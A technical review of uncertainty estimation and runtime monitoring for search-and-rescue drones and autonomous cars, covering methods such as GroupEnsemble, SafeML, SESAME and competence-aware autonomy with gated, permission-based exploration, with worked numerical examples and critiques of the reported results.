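Evidential methods avoid repeated passes by training one network to output an amount of evidence for each class. The evidence sets a parameter for each class, and the class's probability is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. With two classes, parameters of 90 and 10 give the first class a probability of 90 per cent, as do parameters of 9 and 1, but the smaller total indicates much more uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) describes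 this approach as attractive for spotting drones in real time, but leaves open whether the speed advantage remains when a system has to combine two streams of images.

*Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), citing earlier work by Durasov and colleagues, describes a further difficulty with object detection. Most of an image is background, and with the standard training procedure this imbalance makes the network underconfident about the objects it does find. A network that estimates uncertainty in a single pass also doesn't compare alternative versions of the model, so it has to learn from its training data what a lack of evidence looks like.

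*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise for detectors that takes less computation. It applies to detectors with a set of learned "queries", each used to detect an object in the image. The detector runs five separate groups of queries side by side in one pass, with no exchange of information between groups, and software then clusters the overlapping boxes. If only two of the five groups find an object, and their highest score is 0.90, the final score is two fifths of that, or 0.36. The spread of the boxes also gives an uncertainty for the object's position, which an ordinary confidence score doesn't cover.

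They trained the detectors on clear street scenes and tested them on clear scenes and on the same scenes with simulated fog that limited visibility to 150 metres. Accuracy in the table is mean average precision, a standard detection score out of 100. The hybrid applies dropout to the five groups of queries.

| Method | Calibration error, clear | Calibration error, fog | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, fog | Decoder time | Parameters |
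|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 11.8 points | 17.1 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 10.7 ms | 43.2 million |
| Dropout sampling | 10.9 | 14.6 | 38.5 | 26.4 | 18.4 ms | 43.2 million |
| Ensemble of five | 9.8 | 12.1 | 38.8 | 26.4 | 53.4 ms | 89.3 million |
| GroupEnsemble | 10.4 | 14.4 | 38.7 | 26.2 | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |
| Hybrid | 10.4 | 14.0 | 39.2 | 26.6 | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |

The ensemble reduced calibration error in fog by five points but added 43 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 60 centimetres. The hybrid reduced the error by roughly three points and added less than 8 milliseconds. Dropout sampling was as fast as GroupEnsemble here because Yang and colleagues ran its five passes in parallel too.

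These times cover only the decoder, the last major part of the detector, on a workstation graphics card. A complete system on a robot would take longer. But if a supervisor needs several seconds to answer, estimating uncertainty adds little to the total delay. On a small drone, power and memory are likely to be tighter limits than time.

None of the methods improved accuracy in fog by much, with scores ranging only from 26.1 to 26.6. The drone would be better at detecting when to ask for help, but it would find hardly any more people.

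### From a good estimate to a useful alarm

In recent driving tests, uncertainty can rank situations well by risk. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 episodes of simulated driving into ten equal groups by dropout uncertainty. Vehicles crashed, left the road or failed to finish in 1.01 per cent of episodes in the least uncertain group and 14.96 per cent in the most uncertain. Even so, a vehicle that asked for help in every episode of the most uncertain group would not have needed it in about 85 per cent of them. The maps were new to the driving model, but the simulator was the one used in training, so the test did not cover unfamiliar weather.

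The share of images a robot could handle without help depends on how many errors its users will accept. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) measured this for an ensemble of three image classifiers on ordinary ImageNet pictures. If the ensemble set aside the images it was most uncertain about, it could classify the remaining 67.9 per cent with an error rate of 5 per cent. Classifying 80 per cent raised the error rate to 8.49 per cent. A robot held to the 5 per cent limit would hand over nearly a third of its images, even in familiar conditions.

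*Centaur* (2025) tested uncertainty measures for a driving planner, the program that chooses a car's path. Its best measure, based on how evenly the planner's preferences were spread over five groups of possible paths, flagged 62.8 per cent of the frames in which the planner failed. The fallback paths used after a warning were so conservative that they lowered the overall driving score, and the score fell further as the system caught more failures.

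*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) separates uncertainty from danger in drone flights. Its monitor looks for unusual patterns in the drone's control signals rather than using the vision model's variance. On one test set, 90 per cent of its uncertainty flags were correct. The same flags were much weaker as warnings of unsafe flights, catching 13 of 25 and also flagging 17 safe ones. On a larger set, they caught 120 of 138 unsafe flights and flagged 42 safe ones. Uncertainty and danger can differ because a drone may hesitate between two safe routes or fly decisively towards an obstacle.

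A threshold may also miss more errors in new conditions. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examined a detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. When engineers applied an existing threshold to distant objects, uncertainty separated right from wrong detections less well. In rain it separated them about as well as before, but there were more wrong detections. In a hypothetical case where rain raises wrong detections from 20 to 60 per thousand, a monitor that still catches 80 per cent of them misses 12 per thousand instead of 4.

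Recalibration, which adjusts the scores after training, also often fails when conditions change. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested it on 3D object detectors. With corrupted sensor data, the recalibrated scores were nearly as badly calibrated as the uncorrected ones. Versions that also accounted for how typical each input was of the training data did consistently better.

A detector's most dangerous error may be to miss an object entirely. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that a change of conditions harms detectors mainly by making them miss objects, and that recalibration can correct the confidence scores while accuracy still falls. If none of the passes puts a box around a person half-covered by snow, the drone has no scores from which to calculate a variance.

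*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses the problem of missed people directly, with a monitor that accepts or rejects whole images. The detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the familiar images that the monitor accepted, but only 71.4 per cent in the bad-weather images that it accepted at the same threshold. The monitor still did better than the two alternatives in the comparison.

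### Why a model can be steadily and confidently wrong

Suppose the drone sees a floating log, and four passes give scores of 0.94, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.96 for "person", a variance of 0.00005. Adding the same propagated noise as before gives a total of about 0.004, half the total for the dark shape in the snow. By this measure, the vision model is more reliable when it mistakes the log for a person than when it gives more varied scores for a possible victim.

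The arithmetic shows what the variance leaves out. For any set of passes,

average squared error = variance of the outputs + (mean output − correct answer)²

The correct score for the log is 0, so the average squared error is 0.00005 + 0.9025. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, which the drone can't calculate without knowing the correct score. Dropout sampling and ensembles estimate only the first term, the variance. More passes would make that estimate more precise but would not reveal the second term.

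Such agreement can easily arise from the training data. If most of the long, dark shapes in water in the training images were people, every version of the network can learn to label such shapes "person". Switching off a few units won't remove a rule that much of the network has learned. Separately trained networks may all learn it too, because they share the same training images.

A classifier can also be confident about an image that belongs to none of its classes. It has to divide its probability among those classes, and an unfamiliar image may strongly resemble one of them. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. Most methods, including some designed to estimate uncertainty, still gave high confidence to a digit. Ensembles were less prone to this in the photograph tests, but that depends on their members making different predictions.

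Estimating sensor noise doesn't help with the log either, because a sharp picture of it may contain very little noise, and the propagated variance would then correctly be small. High variance is therefore some evidence of trouble, but low variance is much weaker evidence of safety. DroneResponse uses the coverage score as a second check.

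## Search-and-rescue drones that compare the scene with their training data

To calculate the coverage score, a DroneResponse drone needs a record of the conditions in its training images and a way to recognise the same conditions in flight.

### Tagging the training images and the live scene

Abraham and colleagues propose tagging every training image with its covariates, such as weather, light and terrain. Small classifiers, each recognising one attribute such as rain or snow, tag the weather and daylight. A segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to a category, finds water and river bank. During a mission, the same kinds of program tag the live video, and the drone estimates how well its vision model performs under that combination of conditions.

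Some combinations of attributes will be very rare. Suppose that 2 per cent of 10,000 training images show snow, 10 per cent show dusk and 15 per cent show a river bank. If these attributes occur independently, only three images show a snowy river bank at dusk. Each tag has at least 200 images, but three are too few to measure performance on the combination. Abraham and colleagues draw a tree of such percentages for river rescue, using made-up figures to illustrate the method.

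The tagging programs are vision models too, and they can fail in the same bad conditions. If the weather classifier mistakes snow for pale sand, the drone will look up how well it performs on beaches. A weather report or the supervisor's observation is useful because neither depends on the drone's camera.

### The conditional true positive rate

The proposal estimates performance with this formula:

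TPR(fpr | X) = F_M(F_nonM⁻¹(fpr | X) | X)

X is the set of covariates, such as snow at dusk. The false positive rate, fpr, is the share of non-matches that the system wrongly accepts, and engineers set it to a level they can tolerate. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real matches that the system accepts. F_M gives the share of match scores at or below a given value, and F_nonM does the same for non-matches. The inverse, F_nonM⁻¹, converts the chosen false positive rate into a threshold score. F_M then gives the share of real matches at or below that threshold, which is the TPR.

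All of this assumes that a lower score means a better match, as it does when the score is a distance between two images.

Suppose the scores follow bell curves with standard deviations of 0.5. Non-matches average 3, while matches average 1 in clear weather and 2.2 in snow. For a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations below 3, at about 1.84. In clear weather, 95 per cent of matches score below this threshold, compared with only 23 per cent in snow.

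The last three rows of the table show what happens if engineers change the threshold, or if snow also moves the non-matches to 2.8.

| Conditions | Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 1.84 | 1% | 95% |
| Snow | 1.84 | 1% | 23% |
| Snow, with a threshold that accepts 95% of matches | 3.02 | 52% | 95% |
| Snow that also moves non-matches to 2.8 | 1.84 | 2.7% | 23% |
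| The same, with the threshold reset for 1% false positives | 1.64 | 1% | 13% |

Changing the threshold can't restore the clear-weather performance because the two groups of scores now overlap too much, so it makes sense to involve a supervisor.

### What changes when the task is finding people

The formula comes from *Modeling Score Distributions and Continuous Covariates* (McCurrie, Nicholson and colleagues, 2020), a study of biometric matching, the task of deciding whether two images show the same person. The study represents each group of scores as a mixture of bell curves whose positions and weights vary smoothly with the covariates. Results at nearby covariate values can therefore inform an estimate where data are sparse, and the estimate comes with a range that widens as the amount of data decreases.

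They tested this on more than 13,000 photographs of faces, enlarged by different amounts. For reference, they measured a face-matching network's performance at 100 combinations of scale, which took over 17 billion comparisons. Their method used a hundredth of the data and still accounted for 95 to 98 per cent of the variation across those combinations.

Another of their experiments involved faces that earlier researchers had sorted into three age groups, the oldest running from 50 to 70. Most people in that group were near the younger end, so its average probably overstated performance for the oldest faces. A single "snow" tag could have the same problem. If most of the snowy training images show light flurries, the estimate for snow will overstate performance in a blizzard.

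The experiment closest to robotics involved deciding whether two detections in dashcam video were the same pedestrian. The threshold needed to keep false matches at one in a thousand varied greatly with the size of the detections, which is good evidence against using one fixed threshold in all conditions. But every image in the experiment contained a pedestrian, so it did not test whether a model can find one.

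A person detector needs several changes to the method, beginning with the direction of the scores. A detector gives higher scores to likelier people. *A robust approach for ROC curves with covariates* is one of several statistical papers that use this convention, and the 2020 paper gives a form of the curve that becomes, with covariates added:

TPR(fpr | X) = 1 − F_person(F_other⁻¹(1 − fpr | X) | X)

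If engineers used the original formula by mistake, a very good detector would appear to have a true positive rate near zero. The drone would then ask for help all the time.

The meaning of "match" also has to change. McCurrie and colleagues use it for a pair of images of the same person, while Abraham and colleagues describe it as agreement between the attributes of two images. Taken literally, the second definition would measure how well the software pairs snowy images with other snowy images, rather than how often it finds someone in the snow. One group of scores should come from image regions that contain a person, and the other from regions that don't.

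A detector gives no score to a person it misses, so engineers could assign that person the lowest possible score. Otherwise, the estimate would cover only the people it detected. The false positive rate also needs a new definition, because an image contains an almost unlimited number of regions without a person. False alarms per minute of flight would be a more useful measure for a search team.

The hardest requirement to meet is probably labelled pictures of people in snow, preferably ones the model did not train on, because models usually do better on images they have already seen. With only a few such pictures, the method might return a range of 20 to 90 per cent, and a cautiously designed drone would act on the lower figure.

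### Unlisted covariates and harmless surprises

Suppose ice forms on the drone's lens, and nobody listed ice as a covariate. The weather is clear, so the drone looks up its clear-weather performance and finds a true positive rate of 95 per cent, though the real rate may be far lower. The covariate analysis cannot detect this problem, but the uncertainty estimate might, and so might a separate detector for blocked or dirty cameras, such as the one Tesla uses in its cars. Listing more covariates would not fully solve the problem if some have no obvious human description.

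The opposite mistake is to treat a harmless change as dangerous. Autumn leaves might turn the river bank orange, a colour that rarely appears in the training images. If foliage colour is on the list, the coverage score falls and the drone requests human confirmation of every sighting, even if the model still detects people just as well.

A true positive rate measured on labelled autumn pictures would show that the leaves don't reduce detection, whereas a count of training images would show only that leaves are rare in the training data. Abraham and colleagues do not explain how they convert the conditional true positive rate into the coverage score that their rule uses. In this case, how they calculate that score would determine whether the drone interrupts its supervisor.

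### SafeML: measuring distance without a list

Statistical-distance monitors compare live data directly with a sample of the training data, using either the raw inputs or the features that a neural network calculates from them. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposes such a method for classifiers in general. Before deployment, the software records the distribution of each feature's values within each class. During operation, it collects a batch of new samples, groups them by the labels the classifier gives them, and measures how far their distributions are from the recorded ones. The system uses the classifier's output if the distance is small, and switches to an alternative or notifies a person if it is large.

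Image brightness is a simple example of a feature. Suppose 70 per cent of training images have an average brightness of 0.6 or less, but only 25 per cent of the latest frames do. The gap between the two cumulative curves at 0.6 is then 0.45. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest such gap at any brightness. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves, so it also reflects how far the values have shifted.

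Distance is an imperfect guide to accuracy, as one of the first tests showed. Aslansefat and colleagues tested five classifiers on artificial data whose classes no straight line can separate. One of the classifiers could draw only straight boundaries, and in its worst trial it was right 51 per cent of the time. The accuracy estimated from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 77 per cent, and the estimate from another distance was 99 per cent. For the other four classifiers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate was within seven percentage points of the accuracy in the worst trial.

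The original method left open how many samples to collect and what distance should trigger an alarm. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) worked out both for a classifier that labelled driving styles in a car simulator. They first calculated how many samples a statistical test would need to tell the training and test data apart. The largest result was 91, to which they added a margin of about 30 per cent, giving 120 samples, or four seconds at 30 frames a second.

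They first set the threshold to the average distance between the training data and the misclassified test samples. They then raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and counted correct and false alarms at each step. With a moderate driving style, they found a suitable threshold for three of four distance measures, all except Kolmogorov–Smirnov. With a dangerous driving style, the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse.

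Even the better result came from a fairly easy test. A batch counted as a failure only if the classifier got all 120 samples wrong, and as a success if it got 96 right. A batch with 60 right counted as neither, though a supervisor would want an alert about it.

Farhad and colleagues also found that the distance for misclassified data grew as they added samples. A threshold chosen for 120 samples may therefore be wrong for 30, so engineers who shorten the window to get a faster alarm need to set the threshold again.

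Four seconds of drone video may show a single stretch of river, and those 120 nearly identical frames will differ from a training set that covers hundreds of places, even if the vision model is working perfectly. Sampling frames over several minutes would make the comparison fairer but delay the alarm. A window of frames also gives little information about any single detection, because it describes general conditions. One floating log on an ordinary day would hardly change the window's distance from the training data.

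### The SESAME rescue drones

SESAME, an EU-funded project that ran from 2021 to 2023, put SafeML into a search-and-rescue system with three drones. SafeML compares a sliding window of camera images with a reference set from the training data (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Partner Project*). It works alongside DeepKnowledge, which examines activity inside the person detector and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, and SINADRA, which estimates the risk that the drones have missed someone. A drone scans the area again at once if that risk is critical and moves on to its next task if it is low.

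Another component, ConSerts, combines these results with information about the drone's battery, navigation and communications. When confidence in the vision model is low, it can trigger a low-risk manoeuvre or alert the operator.

In the reported scenario, the team assumed an uncertainty threshold of 90 per cent. At a high altitude, the uncertainty from the three programs exceeded this threshold, so the system triggered a descent. Uncertainty then fell to about 75 per cent, and the researchers report that the search algorithm was 99.8 per cent accurate.

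The drone's response is sensible because it changed the conditions that made its vision unreliable and took none of a supervisor's time. But flying lower slows the search. A drone at half the height with the same camera sees a strip of ground half as wide, so it needs about twice as many passes to cover the area.

The accuracy figure is much less convincing. Nikolaou and colleagues don't report the two altitudes or the accuracy before the descent, so readers can't calculate the improvement. They also don't define accuracy, which matters because a program that never reported a person would be 99.8 per cent accurate if 998 of every 1,000 image sections contained nobody. Nor do they state which distance SafeML used, how long its window was, or whether this result came from a real flight or a simulation. Because the uncertainty came from three programs, SafeML's contribution is unknown.

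The 75 per cent is better read as an index that rises in unfamiliar conditions, because it cannot be a probability of error if the accuracy was 99.8 per cent. On that reading, the 90 per cent threshold has no meaning outside this system, and another team would need to find its own.

*SESAME Exercise in Cyprus*, by the KIOS Center of Excellence, describes an earthquake exercise in Larnaca on 2 December 2023, in which civil defence staff and researchers tried SafeML and the project's other tools on search drones. The account contains no measurements. This is common in the field, according to the literature review in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022), which found that researchers rarely study how much safety a monitor adds to the whole system.

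### Telling harmful shift from harmless shift

A large distance from the training data shows that the scene has changed, but not whether the vision model now makes more mistakes, which is the information the supervisor needs. The table compares the two approaches in four invented scenes, assuming that both approaches work as intended.

| Scene | Effect on the vision model | Covariate tags | Statistical distance |
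|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow, rare in training | Misses people | Alarm | Alarm |
| Ice on the lens, not a listed covariate | Misses people | No alarm | Probably an alarm |
| Orange leaves, listed but rare in training | None | False alarm | Probably a false alarm |
| A log on an ordinary river | Mistakes the log for a person | No alarm | No alarm |

Measuring distance on features from inside the network can reduce the false alarms. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes a version of SafeML that uses the network's last layer. Features in that layer should mainly reflect information relevant to the task, so a change in leaf colour might barely affect them even if it alters the pixels a great deal. This works only if the network has learned to ignore leaf colour. If it has wrongly learned to ignore something important, the method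 would miss changes in that too.

Another approach is to learn how a model's error rate relates to the distance between new images and its training data. *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)*, from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, demonstrates this with traffic signs. The engineers corrupted pictures of signs with effects such as blur and fog, then divided them into 1,500 batches of 50. They measured each batch's distance from the training data and the share of signs the model got wrong, and fitted a curve to the results. In operation, the curve is used to convert a distance into an uncertainty between 0 and 1.

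Ten batches of ordinary traffic signs scored between 0 and 0.11, while ten batches of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1. The separation is clear, but this was an easy case because house numbers don't belong to any of a traffic-sign classifier's categories.

The engineers then tried a person detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Batches from COCO scored between 0.01 and 0.15, and batches of street scenes from another collection, Cityscapes, scored between 0.43 and 0.47. The engineers did not report how many people the detector found in the street scenes, so the test shows that the monitor can detect a shift but not that the shift made the detector perform worse. A curve fitted to blur and fog may also predict too many errors when a harmless change, such as a new street layout, produces the same distance as blur or fog would.

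Researchers have proposed automatic methods for setting SafeML's threshold, but *Q-SafeML* (2025) still lists setting it among SafeML's challenges.

A more direct test of harm needs some correct answers from the new conditions. The supervisor already supplies a few by confirming or rejecting sightings, which shows the team whether the vision model was right. If the supervisor confirms 17 of 20 sightings in the snow, the model's sightings there are probably correct between 64 and 95 per cent of the time. That might be enough to let the drones track without asking, provided the supervisor's judgments are accurate and the snow does not get heavier.

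These answers don't cover people whom the model never detected. Checking frames without detections would take too long, because almost all of them would be empty. Instead, a team could fly a drone over some of its own members standing or lying in the snow before the search begins. If the model finds only three out of ten, the team knows that the snow impairs detection, whatever the distance or the coverage score.

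## Oxford's cars and the competence-aware robot: learning where to hand over

A robot that covers the same ground repeatedly can collect test results of this kind as it works. Gurău, Rao and colleagues at the Oxford Robotics Institute used earlier drives along a route to predict where a car's pedestrian detector would fail, so that the car could leave those stretches to a human driver (*Learn from experience*, 2017). Basich and colleagues instead used a person's approvals, refusals and interventions as evidence. In both designs, the robot's freedom to act changes with experience.

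### A success record for each place

At each place along the route, software compares the detector's output with the correct answer. Finding a pedestrian counts as a success, while missing one or labeling a pole as a pedestrian counts as a failure. The detector's true success rate θ at that place is unknown, so the car stores a probability distribution over the possible values of θ.

Gurău and colleagues use a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Both equal 1 at a place the car has never visited, which makes every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Updating the distribution then takes only counting. After k successes in n observations,

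α = 1 + k and β = 1 + n − k

Suppose the detector has succeeded in six of nine observations at one crossing. Then α is 7 and β is 4, and the average of the distribution is 7/11, or 64 per cent. With 60 successes in 90 observations, the average would be almost the same, 66 per cent, but the standard deviation would fall from 14 percentage points to 5, making the estimate much more certain.

Such a record can reveal errors that a model makes consistently and confidently, with low variance. On the Oxford team's test route, a bike rack always produced false pedestrian detections. Each one counts as a failure, so the record for that place gets steadily worse. This works because the rack stays in place, and it would not work for a log drifting down a river, which would be somewhere else by the next flight.

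The formula treats observations as independent, which is optimistic. One pedestrian in nine successive frames could supply all nine observations, in the same light and from nearly the same angle. Empty roads are a different problem, because a frame with no pedestrians and no false detections adds neither a success nor a failure. Such a road could keep its starting distribution no matter how often the car drives along it.

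### The cost of a wrong offer

To turn the record into a decision, engineers choose a required success rate, τ, and class the detector as failing wherever its success rate, θ, is at or below τ. With six successes in nine and a τ of 0.6, the probability that the detector is failing is the part of the beta distribution below 0.6, which is 38 per cent. Because the distribution's parameters are whole numbers, this equals the chance of at least seven successes in ten tries that each succeed 60 per cent of the time.

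The car can make two mistakes. A wrong offer means that it drives itself while the detector is failing, and a wrong denial means that it calls on the driver while the detector is working. Each has a cost, and the car chooses the action with the lower expected loss:

loss from offering = P(failing) × cost of a wrong offer

loss from denying = (1 − P(failing)) × cost of a wrong denial

| Record at the crossing | Cost of a wrong offer (wrong denial = 1) | Loss from offering | Loss from denying | Decision |
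|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 successes in 9 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Offer autonomy |
| 6 successes in 9 | 3 | 1.15 | 0.62 | Deny autonomy |
| 60 successes in 90 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.90 | Offer autonomy |

If wrongly offering autonomy and wrongly withholding it are equally bad, the car drives itself whenever the probability of failing is under one half. If a wrong offer is three times as bad, the limit drops to one quarter. With the longer record in the last row, the same proportion of successes leaves only a 10 per cent chance that the true success rate is 0.6 or less.

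A ratio of three seems low for a car. Missing a pedestrian could easily be a thousand times worse than bothering a driver, and at that ratio the car would need 13 successes and no failures before it drove itself past the crossing. Even then, with τ at 0.6, a detector that is wrong three times in ten still counts as working. The method doesn't include a way to choose the ratio or τ, so engineers have to set both.

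### Eight drives through Milton Keynes

Gurău and colleagues drove one urban route in Milton Keynes, England, eight times over six months, covering 60 kilometres and recording about 70,000 images. They predicted the results of each drive from the other seven.

Labelling that many images by hand was impractical, so a lidar-based pedestrian detector supplied the reference answers. Lidar doesn't depend on daylight, which makes it a useful check on a camera. On a smaller set with 3,627 hand-labelled pedestrians, scores measured against the lidar detections correlated strongly with scores measured against the hand labels. The car needs the lidar only while it builds the record.

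The team compared two ways of choosing which past observations to use. The location method uses all observations recorded near the car's GPS position, so it can assess a whole route before the car sets out. The appearance method matches the live image to earlier images of the same place and uses only the results from the matching images. At night, it relies mainly on earlier night drives, but it can't make a prediction for a place until the car gets there.

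They tested both methods on two detectors, a neural network and an older one built on a support vector machine (SVM). The table gives results for τ = 0.6 as percentages of all frames. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of offers that were wrong.

| Detector and method | Cost of a wrong offer | Wrong denials | Wrong offers | Driven autonomously | Share of offers that were wrong |
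|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, location | 1 | 51.39 | 1.36 | 6.57 | 21 |
| SVM, location | 3 | 54.96 | 0.51 | about 2 | 24 |
| SVM, appearance | 1 | 27.66 | 12.38 | 41.31 | 30 |
| SVM, appearance | 3 | 38.69 | 6.19 | 24.09 | 26 |
| Neural network, location | 1 | 39.65 | 6.88 | 16.59 | 41 |
| Neural network, location | 3 | 44.69 | 2.53 | 7.19 | 35 |
| Neural network, appearance | 1 | 30.7 | 14.1 | 32.7 | 43 |
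| Neural network, appearance | 3 | 38.58 | 7.37 | 18.15 | 41 |

The paper gives 6.57 per cent autonomous driving in both of the first two rows, but the second is probably a misprint, because the other figures imply it should be about 2 per cent.

For the SVM detector with the appearance method, tripling the penalty for a wrong offer of autonomy halved wrong offers, from 12.38 to 6.19 per cent of frames. Most of the improvement came from cutting autonomous driving from 41.31 to 24.09 per cent. When the car did drive itself, it was wrong to do so 30 per cent of the time before the change and 26 per cent after. A car that always drove itself would have been wrong on about 43 per cent of frames, so the record carried some information, but not much.

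These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because a single false detection anywhere in an image made an offer count as wrong. Detecting a nonexistent pedestrian on a distant pavement counted the same as missing a real one in the road.

Gurău and colleagues conclude that both methods make fewer mistakes than a car that always or never drives itself. At this threshold, that isn't true of the location method with the SVM detector, which made a mistake on 53 per cent of frames, compared with 40 per cent for the appearance method. The appearance method also did better when the researchers fixed the amount of autonomous driving. With the car driving itself for half the route, the appearance method made wrong offers on 15.94 per cent of frames, and the location method on 18.39 per cent.

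The neural network had errors in more frames than the older detector, about 51 per cent against 43. Gurău and colleagues suspect that it was finding real pedestrians that the lidar had missed. If so, the record counted correct detections as errors, and some of the offers it classed as wrong were correct.

### A handover every metre

The car in these tests could change its decision every few centimetres. With the neural network and both the detection threshold and τ set to 0.7, it kept the same decision for 1 metre on average. At 50 kilometres an hour, that is about 14 changes a second, so a driver would repeatedly have to take the wheel and release it within a seventh of a second.

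The longest stretch on which the system correctly predicted the detector's performance was 55 metres, or four seconds of driving. Gurău and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers took up to 15 seconds to resume control. A car at the same speed covers about 200 metres in that time, so the slowest drivers would still have been preparing to take over when the stretch ended.

A hysteresis band would remove some of the changes. The car could also make one decision for each 200-metre section, and the location method would let it do so before the trip. But if decisions change every metre, nearly every section contains some bad places. Handing all of those sections to the driver would leave almost no autonomous driving, while judging sections by their average would have the car drive itself through places where the detector is expected to fail. The Oxford team left this problem to future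 work, so the percentages in the table describe frame-by-frame choices that no driver could have carried out, and the error rates of a workable version are unknown.

### Learning from approvals and overrides

Basich and colleagues' competence-aware system has more than two options and gets its evidence from the person who supervises it. At each step, the robot chooses both an action and a level of autonomy. The level determines how the person responds and what the robot can learn from that response.

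| Level | What the person does | What the robot can learn from | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | Nothing | The result depends on how the person acts |
| Verified | Approves or refuses beforehand | Approval or disapproval | If approved, the robot acts. If refused, it stays where it is |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | An override, or none | Without an override, the robot's action takes effect. With one, the person's does |
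| Unsupervised | Nothing | Nothing | The robot's action takes effect |

The last column describes the transition model, which gives the probability of each possible next situation. Suppose a delivery robot estimates an 80 per cent chance that a person will approve its opening a certain door, and it opens such doors successfully 90 per cent of the time. At the verified level, it has a 72 per cent chance of getting through on this attempt. The robot does not know at first how often people will approve or override its actions, so it estimates those rates from their responses.

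Each choice also has a penalty, which in the simplest case is a weighted sum of penalties for the action, for operating at that level and for the burden on the person. The robot plans the whole trip to keep the expected total as low as possible, so it may take a longer route to avoid a door that needs a person.

Basich and colleagues define competence as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, given perfect knowledge of how the person would respond. Competence therefore depends on both the person and the robot. A nervous supervisor who constantly intervenes can make a capable robot less competent in this sense, because every intervention adds to the cost of letting it act.

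*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), a later journal version, gives penalties for a simulated car choosing routes through Amherst, Massachusetts. The penalty is 10 when the person drives by hand, 2 when they approve a manoeuvre, 1 when they supervise one, and 0 when the car drives unsupervised. A refusal adds 3 and an override adds 10. The next table uses these figures in a simplified calculation. It assumes that the person is equally likely to accept a manoeuvre when asked beforehand and when watching, and that the car hands over control after a refusal.

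| Chance that the person accepts | Verified | Supervised | No autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 2 | 10 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 6 | 10 |
| 20% | 12.4 | 9 | 10 |

Supervision always carries a lower penalty than asking first. In the bottom row, the car attempts a manoeuvre that the person will interrupt four times in five instead of handing over at the start. This happens because the simulation assumes that a person who overrides the car then completes the manoeuvre, and an override that comes a second too late adds no extra penalty. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out the handover process altogether. This omission favours supervision over asking.

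### Why raising autonomy needs permission

Unsupervised driving takes no effort from the person, so a planner that only minimises that effort will tend towards it. The robot also has no evidence about an autonomy level it has never used, and its estimates for that level start as a default guess. If it could experiment freely, it would learn which choices are bad by making them.

Basich and colleagues therefore use a method called gated exploration. The robot considers only levels next to the ones it already has, and is more likely to pick those with a low expected cost. If its current permissions include the level, it can proceed. Otherwise it asks the person, and only if they say yes does it add the level to its permissions for that action in that kind of situation.

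In one example, a car is allowed to overtake only when a person is supervising. After many trips, it has learned that people almost never intervene by day, in sparse traffic and with clear visibility, so it asks to overtake unsupervised in those conditions. A "yes" applies to every similar manoeuvre afterwards, so this request has larger consequences than one at the verified level, which covers only a single action.

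The 2022 paper proves that this procedure is "level-safe", meaning that the robot can never use a level that the person would reject, provided that the first permissions include only levels the person would accept and each addition needs that person's consent. The proof is sound, but level-safety offers little assurance against accidents, because a car remains level-safe even if a person who overrates it approves a dangerous level.

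Gated exploration also has no step for removing a level once it has been added. A supervised robot can still drop to a lower level if overrides become frequent, but in the 2020 model unsupervised operation produces no feedback. If the camera deteriorated after the person had given permission for unsupervised operation, the robot would need a separate runtime monitor to detect the problem.

Basich and colleagues recommend starting with tight permissions where failure would have serious consequences, such as near pedestrians or in poor visibility, and looser ones on a quiet highway. Their simulated car initially needs a person's approval before it edges into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Once it is in that lane, waiting for an answer would be dangerous, so the car can't ask for approval and instead relies on the person to override it. The 2022 version dropped verified autonomy from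 this manoeuvre entirely, because the car has to make decisions from second to second.

### Deliveries and overtaking in simulation

In the first experiment, a simulated delivery robot crossed a campus with doors and crosswalks. The robot could see whether a door was blue, green or red, but the meaning of the colours changed from building to building. Some crosswalks had poor visibility, which the robot's model did not include. The robot had to learn from the person's responses which doors and crosswalks it could handle.

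When the robot repeated the same delivery, its use of the four levels changed as follows.

| Trip | No autonomy | Verified | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| After 25 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| After 100 | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| After 150 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

By the end, the robot either acted alone or left the job to a person. It had used the middle levels to gather evidence and gave them up once it had enough. After about 275 responses from the person, it chose the least costly level in almost every situation it could still meet on that delivery, but in only about 90 per cent of situations across the whole campus, because it had stopped visiting the rest. With random deliveries it reached nearly 100 per cent everywhere, but this took about 450 trips and 375 responses.

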